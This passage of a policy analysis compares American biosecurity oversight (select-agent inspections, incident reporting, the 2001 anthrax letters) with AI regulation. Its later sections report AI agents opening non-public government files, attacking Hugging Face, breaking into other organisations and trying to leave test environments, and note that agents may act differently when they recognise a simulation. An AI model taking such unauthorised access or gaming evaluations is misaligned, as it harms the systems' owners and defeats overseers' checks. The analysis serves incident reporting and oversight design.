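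Some evidence supports the proposal. The protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 both did noticeably worse on virus tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Later fine-tuning restored some of Evo 2's ability. This usually counts as evidence against relying on filters, but the proposal's supporters can reasonably argue that it also shows how much the ability depends on having the data. However, the sequences used for the fine-tuning were already public, which weakens this argument. The restrictions would apply only to new data, so they would mainly protect measurements that laboratories have yet to make and would do nothing about genomes that anyone can already download.

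An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules, which would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. These provisions respond to complaints about NIH's genetic privacy committees, which can take months to answer a request and whose decisions are hard to appeal. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing matters most then.

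If the rules worked, developers might be able to release more models openly, because an attacker would lack the data needed to retrain them for harm. But some of the proposed safeguards are unproven. For example, editing a sequence can destroy a hidden mark, and nobody has found a lasting way to hide data from the people who analyse it. Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset posted openly in one country is available in all of them.

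### What secrecy costs

Withholding information from attackers can also keep it from defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The journal let them publish without the gene sequence because there was no treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The secrecy had delayed the correction of this mistake and left health officials more worried than they needed to be.

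Other scientists find errors like this by repeating the work, which they cannot do without the data. Under the IBBIS arrangement, approved researchers can check the screening study, but a reader whom the committee turns down still has to trust the published summary. AI tests are harder to check, because if a company shares neither its test questions nor a version of its model without safeguards, no one else can repeat the test.

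Restricted release has the same drawback as customer screening. Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software is less likely to be on a company's list than a large bank.

Secrecy can also benefit the people who impose it. In a commentary on the botulinum case, Paul Keim, who had chaired NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, called it unethical to hold back research competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left details of the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Publishing those details could help both adversaries and competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

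One way to judge a company's motives for withholding information is to look at who can see it. Microsoft's group gave its sensitive data to an organisation that decides who gets access, so Microsoft's competitors and customers do not have to trust the company. OpenAI said it planned to share more about GPT-4 with outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose, but OpenAI would choose the advisers and make the final decision.

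## Inspection, incident reporting and penalties

A company can withhold its test results and news of its accidents unless someone has a legal right to inspect it. The United States creates that right for biological research in two ways. For select agents, a federal statute binds everyone who holds them, regardless of who funds the work. For gain-of-function research and DNA orders, the government attaches conditions to research funding, so the rules bind only the people and institutions that accept it.

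### Inspectors who need no invitation

Inspectors from CDC or the Department of Agriculture visit a laboratory before it joins the Federal Select Agent Program and at each renewal. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, inspectors may also return when a laboratory wants to add an agent, and they investigate serious breaches and make spot checks, often without warning. The regulations, published in the eCFR, let officials inspect any regulated site without notice and copy its records. CDC describes this as a power to enter at any time "without any preconditions".

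The Federal Select Agent Program reports that inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, about six for every seven registered institutions. Surprise visits matter because inspectors work from checklists, and a laboratory that knows the checklist and the date can fix the listed items and leave other faults alone.

The Federal Select Agent Program matches its response to what inspectors find. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that a laboratory with serious or repeated failings must fix them within 30 days or follow a corrective action plan and send progress reports. In urgent cases the programme can suspend work with one agent, in one room or by one scientist, without closing the whole institution. In 2024 one institution entered a corrective action plan, and the programme referred another to Department of Agriculture investigators and 14 matters to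 the FBI.

Stronger penalties include fines, which the HHS inspector general can impose, and revocation of an institution's registration by the programme, which the institution has 30 days to appeal. Anyone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering commits a federal crime and can go to prison for up to five years. This law applies equally to universities, drug companies and private individuals.

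### Reporting a theft, loss or release

A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must immediately notify CDC or the Department of Agriculture by telephone, fax or email, as well as the police or another law enforcement agency. The first message must name the agent and estimate how much is missing, when it went missing and from which room. The laboratory must then file a form within seven days. It must report the incident even if it has already recovered the agent, so it cannot decide for itself that a report is no longer needed.

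The reporting duty also covers releases, in which a worker is exposed or an agent gets past the primary barriers of the containment area, even if nobody falls ill. The report gives the number of people potentially exposed, the hazard and the laboratory's response.

Several smaller duties help laboratories notice a loss. Staff must tell the responsible official at once about a missing key, a suspicious visitor or any sign that someone has altered the inventory. A laboratory must report any expected shipment that has not arrived within 48 hours of the due time. Scientists must recount their stored samples when a collection moves or when the person in charge of it leaves. Staff who distrust their managers can report anonymously to a government hotline, though the programme recorded only one such report in 2024.

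According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported a small number of incidents that year, and none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. The programme is judging laboratories it supervises, but it can draw on their individual reports.

Incidents have also led to better rules. After the Army's shipments of live anthrax, officials began requiring laboratories in 2017 to validate their methods for killing an agent and keep the data. A scientist must now sign a certificate for each batch, and a copy travels with the material.

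### Penalties that come with the money

The two 2026 policies instead enforce their rules through grants. Under the U.S. Government policy on high-risk research, agencies can revoke the funding of scientists and institutions that violate it and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. NSTM-6, the policy on DNA orders, carries the same penalties, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A five-year ban would hurt the largest universities far more than a fine, because they receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year from NIH. University administrators therefore have a strong reason to make sure their scientists comply.

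Both policies also use the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person, such as a technician who saw a supervisor lie on a form, can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of what it recovers. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case about falsified data in grant applications and reports, and the former employee who brought it received $33.75 million.

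The government has to show that the false statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. Under the research policy, agencies must therefore make every recipient confirm in the award that compliance is material. The policy cites the False Claims Act only by section number, but the legal analysis on Mondaq names it and warns universities about it. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label is relevant but not decisive, so judges would still ask whether the government would actually have withheld the money.

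An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud, but under the research policy a team can still lose its funding for failing to recognise that its work has unexpectedly become dangerous. This gives scientists a reason to keep monitoring their work after they receive a grant, but it could also punish a team for missing a danger that other experts would have missed too.

Most of this is new. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the research policy's terms into their awards, and the government is still phasing in NSTM-6.

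### Where federal money does not reach

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed the main American rules on biological research. Only the select agent programme applied regardless of who paid. Under the other rules, privately funded research was unregulated and officials could not see what it involved. Batalis suggests that private funders voluntarily add safety reviews to their grants. The 2026 policies did not close this gap.

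The gap in oversight of privately funded research covers a minority of the work in biology, but in AI it would cover almost everything at the frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI pay for their models with investors' money and their own revenue. If Congress or the White House copied the biology research policy for AI, a professor with a federal grant would need approval to train a deceptive model for a safety study, while a company could train a far stronger deceptive model without approval.

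An AI version of NSTM-6 would do little better. It would require grantees to buy AI services only from certified developers, as they must now buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Universities are major customers for companies that sell genes but a small part of the market for chatbots and coding tools, so an AI developer that disliked the conditions could stop selling to them.

The government also buys AI for its own use and could attach safety conditions to its contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year, about a hundred times the maximum value of its contract. The government may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on military uses of Claude.

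### What AI has instead

By December 2026, several statutes bound AI developers regardless of who funded them. The strongest is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for these models provide for access by technical means, such as a connection to the model or its source code, but not for unannounced on-site inspections.

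American state laws are weaker. In California, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to let them do so anonymously.

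Developers have had to register under New York's RAISE Act since November, although it is not yet in force. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, the same deadline the state already sets for banks to report hacking. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law, unlike the other two, requires outside audits.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face a case for deceiving consumers, though nobody has tested this.

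Dario Amodei also promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see things an annual audit would miss, such as a test environment that an engineer reconfigured that morning. But these are only promises, and either company could change its mind, as Anthropic did about its pledge to pause.

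### Who the inspectors are

These schemes differ most in who does the looking and who chose them.

| Scheme | Who checks | Who appoints them | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent programme | Federal inspectors | The government | Mostly strong in microbiology, weaker on the newest techniques |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it names | The Commission | Some technical staff, with outside help |
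| California | Nobody routinely, though an emergency office receives reports | The state | Disaster response |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state | Supervising banks and insurers |
| Illinois | Outside auditors | Normally the developer | A young profession with few agreed standards |
| White House accord | An external auditor | The company | Whatever the chosen firm has |
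| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company | The company | Potentially the highest, if they come from groups such as METR |

Checkers with better information tend to depend more on the company they are checking. California's officials do not depend on OpenAI, but they could not tell whether its account of an incident was right. METR could reconstruct what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had said to one another, but only with records that OpenAI controlled.

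In biology, the same inspector can have both independence and knowledge. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the select agent programme delegates none of its inspections, and that its inspectors mostly know the science well enough. However, one former official told them that inspectors often fall behind the latest research methods, and GAO suggested that they get more advice from outside experts, as British inspectors do. The programme is also not fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories it regulates.

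An AI inspectorate would find this harder to copy, because governments struggle to hire AI engineers. Embedded evaluators could fill part of the gap if a government rather than the company chose them and protected them from dismissal. In a roughly similar arrangement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant and limits how long they may stay, so that they do not grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need a similar limit and the right to tell the government what they saw, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise prevent them from warning anyone.

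### The Australian files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and at least ten weeks after the intrusion.

If OpenAI had owed the same duty as a laboratory that loses a vial, it would have had to telephone a regulator and the police in August, on the day it found out, and send a full report within a week. The laboratory's report form could be adapted fairly easily. Instead of the biological agent's name and the quantity released, OpenAI would state which model was involved, how many files the model opened, and whether any of their contents remained in OpenAI's logs or training data. It would also give the time and duration of the access and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. It would have to report even if it had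 deleted everything and closed the route the model used.

The laboratory rule, however, would not have required anyone to tell the Australians. It requires a report to American authorities, which makes sense for a missing vial because the public around the laboratory is most at risk. When an agent enters somebody else's computer, the owner needs to know first, to find out what else the agent touched. An AI version of the rule would need a second duty to warn the owner. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, so it did not know which company to ask.

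The laboratory rule also applies only once somebody discovers the problem, so it would not have shortened the gap between June and August. Discovering a problem sooner depends on monitoring. Select agent laboratories must keep their entry records for three years and explain discrepancies in writing. A developer could likewise log every outside system its agents contact and have someone review the log. If the law required companies to report incidents but not to monitor for them, a company could have fewer incidents to report by monitoring less. The 2026 policy's penalty for failing to recognise dangerous research is one answer to that problem.

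Existing AI laws would probably not have required a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but nothing in the known facts suggests that happened. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI did, agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning of them. However, it is debatable whether opening some files on an Australian portal is serious enough, or whether it should be reported to the EU.

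In biosecurity, a laboratory reports when a biological agent escapes containment, and officials decide how much it matters. Applying the same rule to AI would produce too many reports, because AI agents can make thousands of connections an hour and many of those that break a rule will be trivial, such as loading a web page that the tester forgot to block. A workable trigger might be any unauthorised access to another organisation's non-public systems. That would cover the Australian files, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, but not the web pages.

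### Sharing what went wrong

Some proposals would share reports beyond a single regulator, because other developers may be about to make the same mistake. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts. Each group would get only what it needs, so that a rival could learn about a hazard without learning how to build the model. The paper suggests that developers could start voluntarily and that governments could later make reporting compulsory.

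Batalis recommends a system for reporting AI harms that could combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Combining them would catch more harm, because companies know about failures that never become public, and users may notice harm that a company has not seen or prefers to ignore.

The proposal for a shared registry also covers near misses, in which something went wrong but did no damage, such as an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment, or an engineer who found an open internet connection an hbefore a hacking test. Near misses are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. Anthropic's models first broke into another organisation months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody outside Anthropic knows when it noticed. If it had noticed at once and a registry had passed on a short warning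 about badly isolated tests, OpenAI might have checked its own.

The usual model for a near-miss registry comes from aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. Pilots trust the system in large part because the regulator that punishes them does not run it. American biology has no equivalent that covers all laboratories, since the select agent rules apply only to listed agents.

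Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a report about 1,200 agents exchanging messages would identify the company. Lawyers would worry that victims could use a report in court. Some reports would also be information hazards, because a description of how an agent escaped could help another agent escape or help a criminal. The first users of a registry might therefore have to be a small group of vetted security staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement of this kind among its members in March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not oblige members to tell a government, and developers outside the group receive none of the information.

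A registry that promised leniency for everything would let companies use it to avoid accountability. Aviation's reporting protections exclude accidents and crimes, and an AI registry could make similar exceptions. A developer that found and closed a gap before anything got through would report in confidence and face no penalty. Once an agent had entered someone else's system, as in the Australian case, the developer would have to report under its own name by a fixed deadline.

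## Whether biosecurity oversight has worked in biology

Officials designed biosecurity's tools mainly to prevent disasters that hardly ever happen, so even a spotless record of inspections and incident reports is weak evidence that the tools work. Supporters often cite that record as proof, but anyone who wants to copy the tools for AI needs better evidence and needs to know what burdens they have imposed.

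### What a clean record can prove

Nobody has carried out an attack comparable to the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States in the roughly 25 years since. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n years, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n a year, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the risk is p in every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

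(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean years | Upper limit on yearly risk (3/n) | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 25 | 12% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Twenty-five years without an attack are too few to rule out a risk of 12% a year, which would mean an attack about every eight years. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

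The record is just as weak for comparing outcomes with and without the rules. One deadly attack on the American public in the 25 years up to 2001 suggests a risk of about 4% a year, though a single event is a poor basis for any estimate. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without such an attack would be 36% if the later rules had achieved nothing and 60% if they had halved the risk. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 63% confident that the rules halved the risk.

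Whether oversight has worked also depends on which events people count. In 2013 a Mississippi man mailed letters containing ricin, a select agent, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died, so a count of deadly attacks would not include this case. He had made the ricin from castor beans, and inspections of registered laboratories could not have stopped him.

### Evidence from smaller events

Events that happen often enough to measure are more useful for judging oversight. CDC's refusals of restricted experiments show that the rules changed what scientists did, since some of those laboratories would presumably have gone ahead otherwise. The small number of suspensions under the select agent programme is harder to interpret, because it could reflect careful laboratories or lenient inspectors.

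Test purchases are stronger evidence because the tester knows beforehand what the supplier should do. The MIT researchers measured a failure directly when 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled their orders. Laboratories that hold select agents rarely face a public test of this kind. In 2008, congressional auditors checked perimeter security at the five BSL-4 laboratories then operating in the United States, all registered by the CDC, and found that two lacked most of the 15 controls on their list.

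Near misses provide the most evidence. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release, according to *Pathogen Security*. Of these, 639 concerned releases, 88 concerned losses and none concerned theft. Among 3,412 transfers, investigators confirmed only one loss in transit, of a disease-causing fungus, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

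These figures suggest that registered laboratories rarely lose samples. But the laboratories report the figures themselves, and they would have no missing sample to report if a thief took a trace of one and grew more from it. Throughout those seven years, the US Army was also shipping live anthrax to other laboratories, believing it was dead, so nobody reported the shipments.

Comparing countries might reveal more, because some regulate pathogens quite differently. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on biosafety rules going back to an act of 1900, which required scientists to have certain qualifications and a state licence before they worked with dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* attributes the difference to Americans treating bioterrorism as a security matter and Germans treating it as part of infectious disease control.

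Germany has not had a deadly biological attack either. That could mean the American security rules add little, or only that attacks are rare everywhere. Laboratory accidents are frequent enough to compare, but governments count them differently. Canada requires its licensed laboratories to report exposures to a broad range of pathogens, while the American programme's figures cover only select agents.

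### The anthrax letters

If the FBI is right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker already had the access that a licence is supposed to control. That September and October, the attacker posted at least five envelopes of spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died, 17 fell ill, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The investigation lasted seven years.

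The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, as the sole culprit in the anthrax letter attacks. The central evidence was genetic. Spores from the letters grew into colonies of several unusual types, each with its own mutations. Investigators looked for the same mutations in laboratory samples and traced the spores to a flask, RMR-1029, that Ivins had created and looked after. They then ruled out everyone else with access to it.

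The rest of the case was circumstantial. Just before each posting, Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. His vaccine programme was failing and revived after the attacks. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. The letters were posted in Princeton, New Jersey, in a mailbox near the office of a sorority that had obsessed him for decades. He gave the FBI questionable samples from the flask, and after agents searched his house he threw away a book about codes. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

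No physical evidence tied Ivins to the letters. Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and neither the fibres nor the photocopying marks matched anything they collected. They had also spent years suspecting the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory who became publicly known as a person of interest in 2002. The genetic work later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

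The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the spores descended from the flask, somebody had grown a new batch in between. The committee could not estimate what skills the attacker needed, or whether the work took two days or several months, which weakens the argument from Ivins's late nights. It had no mandate to review the police work and took no view on his guilt.

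Later criticism focused on the genetic tests. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI's four contractors had generally validated their tests, but that each developed them differently and one skipped a step. One of the tests missed 43% of true matches, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but that nobody did them.

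These objections weaken the case against Ivins more than they weaken the case for a laboratory source. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. The Department of Justice knew of no other natural outbreak of the strain. So the spores very probably descended from a laboratory's stock, even if the FBI identified the wrong flask or the wrong man.

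### What the case says about vetting

A federal judge later ordered a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to study Ivins's medical records. According to CBS News, the panel found that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance when he started at Fort Detrick in 1980. He had named his psychiatrist on the forms, but investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel believed the Army could have found the disqualifying information if it had looked, according to Good Morning America.

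The post-2001 rules did not exclude him either. They bar anyone a court has judged mentally ill or the authorities have committed to an institution, but Ivins had seen his psychiatrist voluntarily. CBS News also reported that the Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004 and did not have to repeat its checks until 2009. He kept his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his home. If he was the attacker, he worked legally with the strain used in the attacks for six years afterwards.

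The panel knew it was reading Ivins's records, and any check strict enough to exclude him would also exclude many harmless people. About 8,900 people had clearance for select agents at the end of 2024. If a psychiatric check wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would remove nearly 180 people to find perhaps one who was dangerous. Scientists who knew that seeing a psychiatrist might end their careers would also have a reason to avoid it, and colleagues would lose a chance to notice someone in trouble.

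Limits on what any one person can do avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on a diagnosis. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must now restrict after-hours access to people the responsible official has specifically approved. Under that rule, Ivins would have needed approval to work late at night in the laboratory, although an official who trusted him might have given it.

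The 2001 anthrax letters also exposed a gap in records that licensing can close. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, the list was probably incomplete, because the law then covered only laboratories that had shipped or received it after April 1997. Requiring everyone who holds an agent to register gives investigators a list of places to start. Batalis argues that better methods of tracing a biological attack might also deter people who expect to escape detection.

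### Laboratories nobody knew about

Inspection figures cover only the laboratories that inspectors know about. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse she thought was empty. Inside was a laboratory with about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labeled as containing HIV, malaria or the virus that causes COVID-19. The business that ran it sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. The CDC identified no select agents there, but a House committee complained in November 2023 that the agency had relied on the labels and declined to test the samples.

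Federal oversight had largely missed the lab because it received no federal grants and, as far as CDC could tell, had no select agents. Canada's licensing law would have covered most of the lab's pathogens. The owner might still not have applied for a license, but suppliers could have asked to see one.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (November 2026) describes unlicensed laboratories as one example of how biosecurity relies on luck. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Luck also played a part in 1995, when a man in Ohio who had ordered plague bacteria called the supplier to complain about slow delivery. His description of his planned experiments made the staff suspicious, and they called the CDC. Prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud, because possessing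 the bacteria was legal. A 2001 law made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

Finding a laboratory by accident suggests that others remain undiscovered, but it is not enough to estimate how many. Regulators could estimate the number only by searching at random, for example by checking a sample of the businesses that buy incubators or laboratory mice. No American agency appears to do this.

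### The burden on research

In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades. Researchers in a 2006 study complained most about cost, paperwork, tedious sample counts and difficulty working with foreign colleagues. These surveys took place just after the rules were introduced, when the one-off costs were highest.

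Few of the researchers wanted the rules abolished. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the agents should be regulated, and respondents rated the FBI's background check the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The surveys leave out anyone who left the field or never entered it.

A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya about a professor of infectious diseases who avoided select agents because of the rules. The inspector believed that most researchers did the same. A second former official, whose colleague faced a year's wait for registration, argued that the virus behind COVID-19 should stay off the select agent list because red tape had already slowed research on it. A year is a large part of a typical research grant, but one case does not show how long most laboratories wait.

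The best attempt to measure the effect of the rules counted scientific papers published before and after 2002 and compared the counts with research funding. It used *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
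| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost per paper rose in all three fields, but much more for the regulated agents. After allowing for the change in *Klebsiella* research, it rose almost fourfold for anthrax and about 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules cannot explain the whole increase, because biodefence funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and much of it probably went to animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, which cost more than bench work.

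Other figures from the same study point the opposite way. After 2002, the number of papers on both agents rose sharply and more institutions took part. New scientists also entered the field, although many soon left. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. *Pathogen Security* reviews this literature and finds the evidence too contradictory to settle whether the rules hindered research. Stephen Morse of CDC, who wrote it, had helped lead the committee that designed the original list, but he reports the unfavourable figures in full.

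Oversight can also reduce safety by discouraging research. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* argues that a list of agents may discourage work on those it names and draw attention away from the rest. It gives the example of Zika, which few experts expected to become a pandemic threat. Delays can also lead honest scientists to break rules. Homeland Security Newswire counts researchers who evade shipping rules to avoid bureaucracy among the main risks at the border.

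### Late rules and frequent rewrites

Most American biosecurity rules followed an embarrassing or deadly event.

| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Ohio buys plague bacteria, 1995 | Registration for transfers takes effect in 1997 | 2 years |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration for possession takes effect in 2003 | Under 2 years |
| *Guardian* reporter buys smallpox DNA, 2006 | Voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 | 4 years |
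| FBI blames an insider for the letters, 2008 | Stricter rules for the most dangerous agents in 2012 | 4 years |
| Laboratory discovers the Army's live anthrax shipments, 2015 | Rules on proving that an agent is dead in 2017 | 2 years |

Epstein and colleagues describe the history of DNA screening as a series of reactive steps by government and companies. Waiting for an incident shows officials which weakness matters and gives Congress a reason to act, while rules written in advance might have guarded against the wrong thing. But waiting works only if the first incident is small enough to learn from. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, whereas a contagious virus might have killed far more before anyone could write a rule.

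The rules on risky research have changed most often. A virologist who began studying bird flu in 2011 has since worked under at least five sets of rules, counting the 2014 pause and the 2025 interim definition. Some of these changes were improvements, but each required universities to retrain staff and reassess projects.

DNA screening had a similar interruption. The November 2026 policy came 15 months after its deadline and will not take full effect until October 2027. Federally funded scientists will by then have spent almost two and a half years, since the May 2025 order that called for the policy, without a settled and complete set of rules for buying DNA.

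The select agent programme has changed much less, largely because it rests on a statute. Only Congress can repeal the duty to register, whereas a president can replace a White House policy by signing a new one. This stability also makes the programme slow to update, and officials spent four years on the latest revision of the list.

### Faults of biology and faults of regulation

Some of these weaknesses come from the organisms themselves. Anthrax lives in soil, and castor beans, the source of ricin, grow in gardens, so a person can obtain either without going through a registered laboratory. Pathogens also multiply, so an inventory is not a reliable way to detect the theft of a small sample.

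A biological attack could also be mistaken for ordinary illness, so the 25 clean years are slightly less certain than they look. The first people with skin anthrax in 2001 were diagnosed with conditions such as spider bites, and doctors and police suspected terrorism only after two employees of the same Florida company happened to enter the same hospital.

The other faults would affect the regulation of any fast-moving technology. Officials write rules after accidents, miss their own deadlines and replace one another's policies. They know most about the institutions that cooperate, which also bear most of the burden. Background checks miss the threat from a trusted employee with a clean record, whether that person handles spores or model weights.

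Part of the difficulty of judging prevention is specific to biology, because nobody can stage repeated pandemics to see how often the safeguards hold. Developers can run an AI agent through a simulated attack hundreds of times. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a forbidden action would put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the risk per run, and the test could take an afternoon. That bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. An agent may behave differently when it recognises a simulation, and a risk of 1% per run is far too high for a system that runs millions of times a day.
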